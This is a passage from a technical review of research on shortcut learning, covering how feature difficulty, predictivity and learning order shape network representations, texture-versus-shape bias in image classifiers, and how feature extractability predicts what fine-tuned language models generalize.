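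Even so, the easy feature dominated the last hidden layer. It explained over half of the variance there, and the parity only about 5%, according to figures in a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance this feature explained kept growing long afterward, especially while the network was getting better at the parity.

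The easy feature may explain more of the variance because the network learned it first. The 2024 study tested this by training some networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then adding the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the parity feature narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance.

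Another reason is that a complex feature can be represented in more ways. A network can build XOR from "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", or from "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1". These intermediate results take up variance that the parity value doesn't explain. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured how much variance all 16 combinations of the four relevant bits explained together. A large gap remained when the network was trained on both features simultaneously, but it disappeared when the network had learned the parity first. In some of those cases, the parity's bits explained slightly more than the easy feature. Learning order and the variety of possible representations together seem to account for most of the difference.

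Rare features also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns common features earlier, but part of the effect follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount d, it contributes p(1 − p)·d² to the variance, where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it. That is 0.25·d² for a feature present in half of inputs and 0.09·d² for one present in 10%.

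Networks don't always favor easy features. Some ResNets trained to report an object's color, shape and texture represented shape most strongly, although they learned color first. In the bit experiments, networks trained with both the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one by the end of training.

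These differences can bring back a shortcut when someone reuses the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This preference did not reduce their accuracy, but it shows why retraining a final layer requires data in which the shortcut no longer reliably predicts the label.

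The size of the variance gap may explain the preference. A feature with ten times the variance of another has about 3.2 times its scale, so the easy feature acts as an amplified input to the new classifier. By the earlier formula for linear models, gradient descent would at first learn it roughly ten times as fast. The order in which one layer learns its features can therefore affect how available they are to the next layer.

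### What interpretability methods can miss

Many methods for working out what a network computes start with whatever varies most in its activations. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions of greatest variance, and researchers often keep only the first few. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two directions from the network with two outputs, its output for the easy feature was still perfectly accurate. Its output for the parity was no better than chance unless they kept at least four. A plot of the first two directions would show two neat clusters, and someone who looked only at that plot could easily conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

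Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness. They try to break activations down into many separately interpretable features, and they are trained to reconstruct the activations with as little squared error as possible. Leaving out a feature that explains little variance adds little to that error. Lampinen and colleagues raise this risk but don't test it.

Comparisons between networks can also mislead. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, two networks that both computed parities could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

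Changing the activations directly gives stronger evidence than measuring them. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with one feature, the network's answers for that feature reversed. Its answers for the other feature didn't change unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the parity answers took a smaller shift, so the parity feature was just as important to its own answers even though it explained less variance.

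But an experimenter first has to choose which direction to change. *Representation biases* points out that researchers usually choose with the same variance-based tools, so they may confirm that the easy feature matters without finding the hard one. A large intervention on one feature may also hide the contributions of others. The paper recommends starting from a full account of the network's behavior. If the network reports parities correctly, an explanation that contains only the easy feature must be incomplete.

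Probes test only for features that the researcher has already named. Even when a probe can read a feature, the network may not use it, as with the linear feature that remained readable when it was useless. A large enough probe may even compute the feature from other information in the activations instead of reading it directly.

A probe may miss a feature that is present, as when someone uses a linear probe to look for an XOR. *Representation biases* gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result affects the output, but no one can read these results without the key. Such calculations are very slow, and features in trained networks are unlikely to be this hard to read, but the example shows that a system can use a feature that no practical probe can find.

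## Texture and shape in image classifiers

Researchers often cite image classifiers' preference for texture over shape as an example of shortcut learning. Hermann and colleagues illustrate it with a hairless cat, whose wrinkly skin might lead a network to classify it as an elephant. They suggest that texture is highly available because it covers so much of an image. This explanation is hard to test because nobody controlled how well texture and shape predict the labels in ImageNet. Some researchers dispute that networks prefer texture at all.

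### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the claim famous in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They took 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories, such as cats, clocks and bottles, and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin. They combined these into 1,280 cue-conflict images, including a cat with elephant skin, using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. All four networks in the study had classified every source photograph correctly, so they could recognize each cue in its original form.

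The networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
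| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Many answers match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that their own ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It named neither in the remaining 40%.

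Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which they replaced each photograph's textures with the style of a randomly chosen painting. The network's shape bias was 81%, so the same architecture can learn to use shape when texture carries no information about the label. But stylizing the images removed texture's predictivity, so the result doesn't show whether texture was also easier to extract than shape.

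### Why texture might be easier to use

A network can recognize fur from a small patch anywhere on a cat, but it has to combine distant parts of the image to recognize the cat's outline. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that can use only small patches and can't relate one patch to another. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's five best guesses included the correct ImageNet label for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Stylized-ImageNet, the BagNet scored 10.0% and the ResNet-50 79.0%.

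Tiny patches are easy to use, but they also predict ImageNet's labels well, so even an ideal classifier should give them some weight. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith note that ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, which a network may have to tell apart by their coats. For those classes, texture may be closer to a core feature than to a shortcut. Nobody knows how an optimal ImageNet classifier would label a cat with elephant skin, so researchers can't calculate shortcut bias here as they can for two Gaussian features.

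A different weakness of the argument from area is that it may explain the test result without explaining what the network learned from photographs. Texture fills a whole cue-conflict image, including the background, but in an ordinary photograph a cat's fur covers only the cat, so its texture and shape occupy the same part of the image.

Cropping is a more plausible influence on learning. Standard training uses a random rectangle from each photograph, enlarged to full size. The rectangle can cover as little as 8% of the photograph. Such a small crop often cuts off most of an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur.

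Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this by training four kinds of network on central crops instead. Shape bias rose in all four, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, though texture still won most conflicts. They then went back to random crops and added changes to the training images one after another:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
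|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + distorted colors | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent changes | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The number of shape answers more than tripled, so the network didn't just get worse at recognizing texture. But these changes also affect predictivity. A crop without an outline contains less information about shape, and blur and noise make texture less reliable. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith attribute the effect of cropping to shape becoming a less reliable feature. Predictivity in the images the network receives could account for most of the results in the table.

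Changing the training objective had smaller effects. One ResNet-50 learned to tell how far an image had been rotated, then received a new final layer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels throughout, mainly because it gave fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%). It gave hardly any more shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%). Another network learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same photograph, and its shape bias was 37.0%. A network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

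A different experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring availability. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained new networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One dataset contained large letters built from small ones, with the large letter as the "shape" and the small one as the "texture". Each cue perfectly predicted its own label, so neither was more predictive. Networks learned the shape at least as accurately as the texture, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the shape than the texture. This is good evidence against the idea that texture is always easier for convolutional networks to learn, although small letters are an unusual kind of texture.

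The texture-biased networks still retained some information about shape, and could have used it more than their answers suggest. Linear probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in cue-conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. Probes on a late layer of ResNet-50 identified the shape with 66.2% accuracy and the texture with 80.9%.

### Fading the background

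*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) adapts a test that psychologists use with children. A child sees an object with an invented name, such as "dax", and then chooses which of two other objects is also a dax. One has the same shape as the first object and the other has the same texture. For networks, Tartaglini and colleagues compared the activations just before the final layer. They counted the image with activations more similar to those for the first image as the network's choice.

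In one experiment, the texture outside the object was gradually faded to white in images from Geirhos and colleagues. With the original backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the shape in only 2% of trials. With white backgrounds, it chose the shape slightly more often than the texture. Vision transformers chose the shape in 70–80% of trials, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels did so in nearly all.

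An untrained ResNet-50 also favored shape strongly, perhaps because the matching shapes were in exactly the same place. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. All the networks still chose shape more often than texture, though less often when the objects were larger. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, the networks chose shape less often, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. When these unfamiliar objects varied in position, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape at close to the chance rate, while the trained one chose it more often.

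These results show that the outcome of a conflict test depends on how much of each cue the image contains. They don't show that a large area made texture easier to learn, because the fading happened after training and left the networks unchanged.

The result also depends on how the experimenter fills the outline. Tartaglini and colleagues note that two earlier studies, one of them by Geirhos and colleagues, put textures inside silhouettes and still found that classifiers relied more on texture than on shape. In those images, a piece of a photograph of another object replaced everything inside the outline. This could remove the outlined object's inner details, such as a cat's eyes, and add recognizable parts of the other object. Style transfer preserves more of the outlined object's inner structure.

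### When shape is the easier feature

In Hermann and Lampinen's images, shape was easier than texture to decode from untrained networks, and it remained easier after training on data where both features predicted the label perfectly. This suggests that texture is not always more available than shape.

The design of the images may explain this result. Each object fit inside a square that covered about a third of the image, and only the object had texture. They rotated the texture independently of the shape, so the same pattern could appear at many angles. They also didn't crop the training images, so every outline stayed complete. But a network could identify each texture from a region of at most 10 by 10 pixels, so a texture isn't necessarily more available than a shape just because it can be recognized from a small patch.

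"Texture" also covers different things. For Geirhos and colleagues, it means any region whose statistics are the same throughout, and their "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles side by side. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith counted small letters as texture in one dataset and the type of noise added to a photograph in another. One of these might be easier for a network to use than an object's outline and another harder, so neither "texture" nor "shape" corresponds to a fixed level of availability. Availability also depends on drawing style, size, variation and what the training images leave visible.

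### Removing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute that the networks have a texture bias. They argue that the textures in cue-conflict images also contain color and pieces of shape, such as the contours of a clock face. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

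Their alternative is a suppression test, which weakens one feature in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy remains. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To weaken texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping strong edges. To remove color, they made the image gray. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that each observer kept:

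| Observer | Outline disrupted (3×3) | Parts disrupted (6×6) | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

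The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the experimenters disrupted the parts than when they smoothed the texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. In support of this, the network did fairly well with pieces about 75 pixels wide but badly with pieces about 37 pixels wide. If it had needed only patterns a few pixels across, the smaller pieces should have been enough, unless the new edges between them reduced its accuracy.

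A suppression test and a conflict test can give different results for the same network. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of 3t + s, where t is +1 if the texture points to the first class, −1 if it points to the second and 0 if the experimenter has removed it, and s does the same for shape. An ordinary image of the first class scores 4. It scores 1 without texture and 3 without shape. The network still classifies it correctly in both cases, so a suppression test shows no reliance on either feature. In a conflict test, an image with the texture of the first class and the shape of the second scores 2, so the network chooses the first class. It follows texture in every such conflict, which gives it a shape bias of 0%.

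So a suppression test shows whether a network can classify images without a feature, even if the network follows that feature whenever features conflict. This test is more useful for predicting how a network will do when poor focus hides the texture, while the conflict test is more relevant to the hairless cat, whose texture is misleading.

Burgert and colleagues' figures for texture and shape aren't directly comparable, because the changes they made to the images weren't equally strong. By their measurements on ImageNet photographs, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. Such photographs probably contain several clear cues, so a network can lose one and still do well.

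Comparing observers within one column is safer. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by only about 2%. The network therefore depended on texture more than people did, even if it depended still more on local shape. This supports a weaker version of the original claim.

### Testing each cue by itself

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which textures the original cue-conflict images showed. Their agreement score was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People may have chosen the shape so often partly because they couldn't identify the texture.

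Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate images for shape and texture, using ten categories that people easily recognize by shape and ten that they easily recognize by texture. They measured how high a network ranked the correct label among all its labels. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original. This balance depends partly on which categories the experimenters chose and how clearly they showed each cue. A score of 0.5 is a convenient midpoint and not the score of an optimal classifier.

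Their test also shows that the usual shape-bias score can rise while a network is getting worse at recognizing shape, if it is getting worse at recognizing texture even faster. When they stored a network's weights with fewer and fewer bits, its accuracy fell but its shape bias on the original images rose. On the new test, the network became worse at recognizing both shape and texture.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by holding texture constant. Both images in a pair are made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so small patches were of almost no use. Training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but had little or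 no effect on the anagram score. A network can thus learn to rely less on texture without getting much better at recognizing how an object's parts fit together.

### Tasks where texture matters

Burgert and colleagues also applied their suppression test to medical and satellite images, training the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on each collection. The medical networks depended more on color, and the satellite networks more on texture, than networks trained on everyday photographs. Since the architecture was the same, the data must account for much of the difference. Color can help diagnose a skin condition, and fields and housing have characteristic surface patterns, so these networks may have relied on the most predictive features.

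Networks don't always favor fine texture. Şirin and colleagues improved accuracy on texture-based tasks by removing low frequencies from the images, so the original networks had made too little use of fine texture. This suggests that fine texture isn't always the most available feature. They attribute the low-frequency signal mainly to shading, camera effects and other background properties, so it isn't the same as an object's shape.

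They found a similar problem in photographs of everyday subjects such as rabbits and flowers. They trained networks on images from four settings, such as grass or rock, and tested them on a fifth. Removing the low frequencies raised accuracy in the new setting by up to 8%. Lower image resolution increased the networks' dependence on low frequencies, which is another reason to specify the input format when ranking features by availability.

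### Where newer networks stand

Newer networks tend to be less biased toward texture than the 2018 networks. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. When these models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias on the original cue-conflict images ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but far below the 96% for humans.

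The language model seems to explain little of this increase. Many of the models used an image network from CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and already had a shape bias of about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues compared the shape bias of 11 vision-language models with that of their image networks and found a statistically significant difference in only four, of which two were higher and two lower. Instructions had a moderate effect, moving one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%.

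It is harder to determine why CLIP differs from the older networks, because it not only learned from language but also saw 400 million images, compared with about 1.3 million in ImageNet. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) offers a more direct comparison on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In its conflict test, standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

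Training on language can help, but it isn't necessary. In Doshi and colleagues' anagram test, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a language-trained transformer of the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, scored 77.8%. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, scored 61.1%. Like CLIP, DINOv2 learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so the amount of data may matter as much as the training objective.

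Larger networks may also behave more like people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network with 22 billion parameters matched human preferences between shape and texture better than any earlier network. The largest comparable vision transformer before it had 4 billion parameters.

The evidence for architecture as an explanation is weaker. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith measured a shape bias of 23.2% for a ResNet-50 and 20.2% for a version that replaced convolution with attention, the main operation in transformers. In Burgert and colleagues' suppression test, modern training closed most of the gap between a ResNet-50's results and a vision transformer's.

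Researchers have found other ways to shift the preference. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images and sometimes their labels too, lean much more toward shape than traditional convolutional networks. *The Shape of Events* (2026) found a large shift toward shape after transferring knowledge from a network trained on event-camera data, which mainly record moving edges. Following Burgert and colleagues, it describes this as a change in preference and doesn't claim that the network depends less on texture.

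Shape bias scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) calculates a shape bias for each category and reports the median. A single score calculated over all images gives more weight to categories the network recognizes often, so the two methods can produce different scores for the same network.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested more recent vision-language models on seven other conflicts. One combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People named the low-frequency object in 79.5% of their valid answers, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. The models followed fine detail more than people did. This doesn't amount to a texture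 bias, because high frequencies also carry sharp outlines, and what people see in such images depends on image size and viewing distance.

Another conflict between cues comes closer to separating shape from texture. Any image can be broken down into waves, whose amplitudes describe how much coarse and fine variation the image contains and whose phases largely determine where its edges fall. When an image combined the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, all the models almost always classified it by the phases, as people did. But the amplitudes alone may be too weak a cue to identify an object, so this result doesn't show how the models would treat a clearly recognizable texture.

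Instructions could make these models name an overlaid word instead of the pictured object in more than 98% of cases, but had much less effect on whether they used low or high frequencies. For several of the cues that instructions had little effect on, probes found only a weak signal in the information that reaches the language model. The researchers then trained small additional inputs to the image network without changing its weights. These inputs made the models use the chosen frequency range in at least 87% of cases, so the network could already extract both cues even though instructions couldn't make the model use them.

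## Extractability and what fine-tuned language models learn

Fine-tuned language models often ignore grammatical information that probes could read from them before fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts with a well-known example. When BERT is fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another, it predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy, and that information would distinguish the two meanings.

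Predictivity might explain part of this. In the fine-tuning data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of word overlap were labeled "entailment". If BERT identified the roles correctly in 90% of sentences, with independent errors, it would get both sentences in a pair right only 81% of the time. Word overlap could then predict the label more accurately than the roles BERT identified.

Lovering and colleagues therefore built datasets in which they controlled how well each feature predicted the label. They expected a model's use of the core feature to depend on how extractable that feature is compared with the shortcut, and on how many fine-tuning examples contradict the shortcut.

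### Four kinds of example

Each dataset has one core feature, which always determines the label, and one shortcut feature. This gives four kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Core feature | Shortcut feature | Label | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | present | present | 1 | half of the remainder |
| Neither | absent | absent | 0 | half of the remainder |
| Shortcut only | absent | present | 0 | 0% to 50% |
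| Core only | present | absent | 1 | none |

Lovering and colleagues set the share of shortcut-only examples, which are the counterexamples to the shortcut, to 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. At 0%, both features predict the label perfectly. At 10%, the core feature still does, but the shortcut has a predictivity of 90%, so an optimal classifier would ignore the shortcut.

They measured extractability by minimum description length and divided the shortcut's description length by the core feature's. If the shortcut takes 300 bits and the core feature takes 100, the ratio is 3 and the core feature is easier to extract. If the core feature instead takes 600 bits, the ratio is 0.5 and the shortcut is easier to extract.

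Because the training data contains no core-only examples, a model that answers 1 only when both features are present fits it as well as a model that uses the core feature alone. The two models give different answers only on core-only examples. Lovering and colleagues included such examples in their tests on number sequences but not in their tests on English sentences, where core-only examples are often hard to generate.

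### Number sequences

For the first experiment, they trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to describe. They tried four core features:

| Core feature | Description length |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 290 bits |
| It begins with a repeated number | 176,000 bits |
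| Two neighboring numbers are equal | 242,000 bits |
| The first number equals the last | 398,000 bits |

When the core feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data, or about 200 sequences, contradicted the shortcut. When the core feature was instead whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

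The experiment mostly compares one easy core feature with three extremely hard ones, so it doesn't show what happens in between. The longest description lengths are also hard to interpret. Sending 200,000 labels without a probe takes 200,000 bits, and two of the core features took more than that. Lovering and colleagues explain that probes trained on the first small blocks of data overfit, then made mistakes on the next block that added many bits. These lengths therefore partly reflect how badly a probe does with little data.

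With the harder core features, the networks eventually did well on sequences that contained both features, but not on sequences that contained only the core feature. A network that had learned to require both features would behave this way.

### Twenty grammar tasks

In the second experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used three grammatical rules, and the core feature for each was whether a sentence followed it. For example, subject-verb agreement allows "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" but not the same sentence with "wounds". One shortcut for this rule was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "Lawyer" is singular in both versions, so the ungrammatical one is a counterexample to the shortcut.

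Another rule concerns words such as "ever", which need a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, although both contain a negation. The last rule covers sentences such as "I know what he recognized", where the verb's object comes earlier than usual. Other shortcuts included sentence length, verb tense and particular words. Combining rules, shortcuts and sentence templates gave 20 datasets of about 2,000 training sentences each, so a counterexample rate of 0.1% meant two sentences.

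The experiments covered four pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and an LSTM that started from GloVe's pretrained word vectors. The transformers learned to use the core feature without counterexamples when it was easier to extract than the shortcut, but they needed many when it was much harder to extract.

A later version of *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* summarizes the results with each model's rank correlation between extractability and average test score across all counterexample rates. This average is high if the model readily uses the core feature.

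| Model | Ratio of lengths | Difference in lengths | Core feature's length alone | Shortcut's length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| GloVe LSTM | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The ratio of the two features' lengths predicted the behavior of BERT and GPT-2 better than either length alone. For T5, the core feature's length predicted the score much better than the ratio did, and the shortcut's length hardly mattered. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's length alone did almost as well as the ratio. The evidence that models weigh one feature's extractability against the other's is therefore stronger for BERT and GPT-2 than for T5 and RoBERTa. With only 20 datasets, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. That interval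 assumes the datasets are independent, but many of them share a grammatical rule.

The weak result for the GloVe model may reflect how little its scores varied. It could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks, and for most of those it needed a counterexample rate of 50%. An earlier version of the paper instead correlated the ratio with the lowest rate at which a model became nearly perfect. That correlation was −0.58 for the GloVe model, −0.67 for T5 and −0.82 for BERT. (It is negative because an easier core feature needs fewer counterexamples.)

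Marty and colleagues' compression account gives a reason to prefer the difference in lengths to the ratio: a model should switch from the shortcut to the core feature when relying on the shortcut wastes more bits than the extra bits needed to learn the core feature. With 2,000 sentences, the shortcut wastes about 20 bits at a counterexample rate of 0.1%, 140 at 1% and 480 at 5%. The difference did predict scores better than the ratio for three of the four transformers.

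### A probe that is itself fine-tuned

Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. A dataset with more complicated sentences, for example, might slow down the probe and lower the final model's score for unrelated reasons. They suggest changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, perhaps by training the model to parse sentences, and checking whether the model's preference changes.

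Another problem is that Lovering and colleagues trained their probe without freezing the network, so their description lengths show how quickly the whole pretrained model learns to detect a feature. This may well be the better measure for forecasting fine-tuning, but it doesn't fully connect the result to the original puzzle, which came from probes on frozen activations.

For the English sentences, the probe's task also overlaps with the task it is supposed to predict. Lovering and colleagues measured the core feature's description length by training a classifier to tell "both" examples from shortcut-only ones, and the final model has to make the same distinction to do well on counterexamples. Some correlation is therefore unsurprising, and this overlap may partly explain T5's correlation of −0.91. The result is still informative, because the probe had no competing shortcut to use and the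 final model saw few counterexamples or none, but a separate measure would be more convincing.

Ordinary frozen probes can help predict how well models do after fine-tuning. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) predicted accuracy on six language tasks from three probe results per task, with errors 40–80% smaller than with random numbers. But 20 of their 25 models were copies they had deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text, so the probes may mainly have detected the damage. The researchers also predicted only accuracy, not which feature a model would use.

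### Facts that newer models can build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used a frozen probe on eleven newer models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took relations the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. If "crab" replaces Europe, for example, the new answer for Paris is "crab". They fine-tuned each model on some of the places without explaining the rule, then asked it about others, such as Munich.

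Every model learned its training examples perfectly, which it could have done by memorizing them. But answering correctly for Munich required information about continents that the model had already learned. The old relation determined the new label in every case, so differences in predictivity can't explain why some relations generalized better than others.

Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read each relation's answers from a model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, this accuracy correlated with generalization after fine-tuning at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could state the original facts, how often the subjects of those facts appeared in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

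So a model may be able to state a fact but not build on it. The models' mistakes fit this explanation too. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, the corresponding original answer was "Asia". These original answers were more often among the probe's top predictions than among the pretrained model's.

The probe and the fine-tuned model performed very similar tasks, since both learned from the same examples to group places by continent and then classified new places. The high correlation suggests that fine-tuning mostly used groupings that were already easy to extract, even though it could change every weight. This supports Lovering and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning may not help a model use a feature that is hard to extract after pretraining.

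However, the probe used only the 16 directions in which the activations varied most. A relation that was linearly readable but accounted for little variance would have scored poorly, so the measure combines readability with share of variance. Mehri and Schütze also didn't include a competing shortcut or change how readable a relation was. Their results are strong evidence that readability predicts generalization, but not that it determines which of two competing features a model uses.

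### More pretraining changes the preference

Pretraining on more text should make grammatical features easier to extract, so varying the amount of text is another way to test the hypothesis. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks that paired a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the".

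In the basic version of each task, both features predicted the label perfectly. In other versions, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples had labels that matched the grammatical feature and contradicted the surface one. These examples included both core-only and shortcut-only sentences, so a rule that required both features would not fit them. The test sentences came from different templates, which made it harder for a model to succeed by memorizing sentence patterns.

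| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed before the grammatical feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | often none |

Even the public version often followed the surface feature when there were no counterexamples. The outcome also depended on the pair of features. Most of the models relied more on grammar than on sentence length, but much more on title-case capitalization than on grammar. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", the public version usually followed the grammatical feature, even though checking for one common word seems much simpler.

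Most of the models learned the grammatical features when Warstadt and colleagues trained them on those features alone. The main exceptions were two features that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical features early but learn to prefer them much later.

This doesn't contradict the extractability hypothesis by itself, because a feature that is already learnable can become easier to extract. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) measured description lengths for grammatical and semantic features in the same models, using frozen activations. Most of the improvement came within the first 100 million words. The preference for grammar kept growing between 100 million and 30 billion words, so the extractability of grammatical features may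 not fully explain it.

The mismatch isn't decisive, because the two studies used different features and the description lengths covered only linguistic ones. Grammar would still gain a relative advantage if surface features became harder to extract with more pretraining. The public RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages in addition to books and Wikipedia, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of its stronger preference for grammar.

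More recent work suggests that extra pretraining and extra parameters can have opposite effects on how language models generalize. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies property induction, the inference that a property of some members of a category also holds for others. Language models that had seen more text before learning a new set of categories generally made these inferences more strongly. But when the amount of data was fixed, larger models tended to make them more weakly, possibly because they relied more on memorization.

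### When an easier shortcut needs fewer counterexamples

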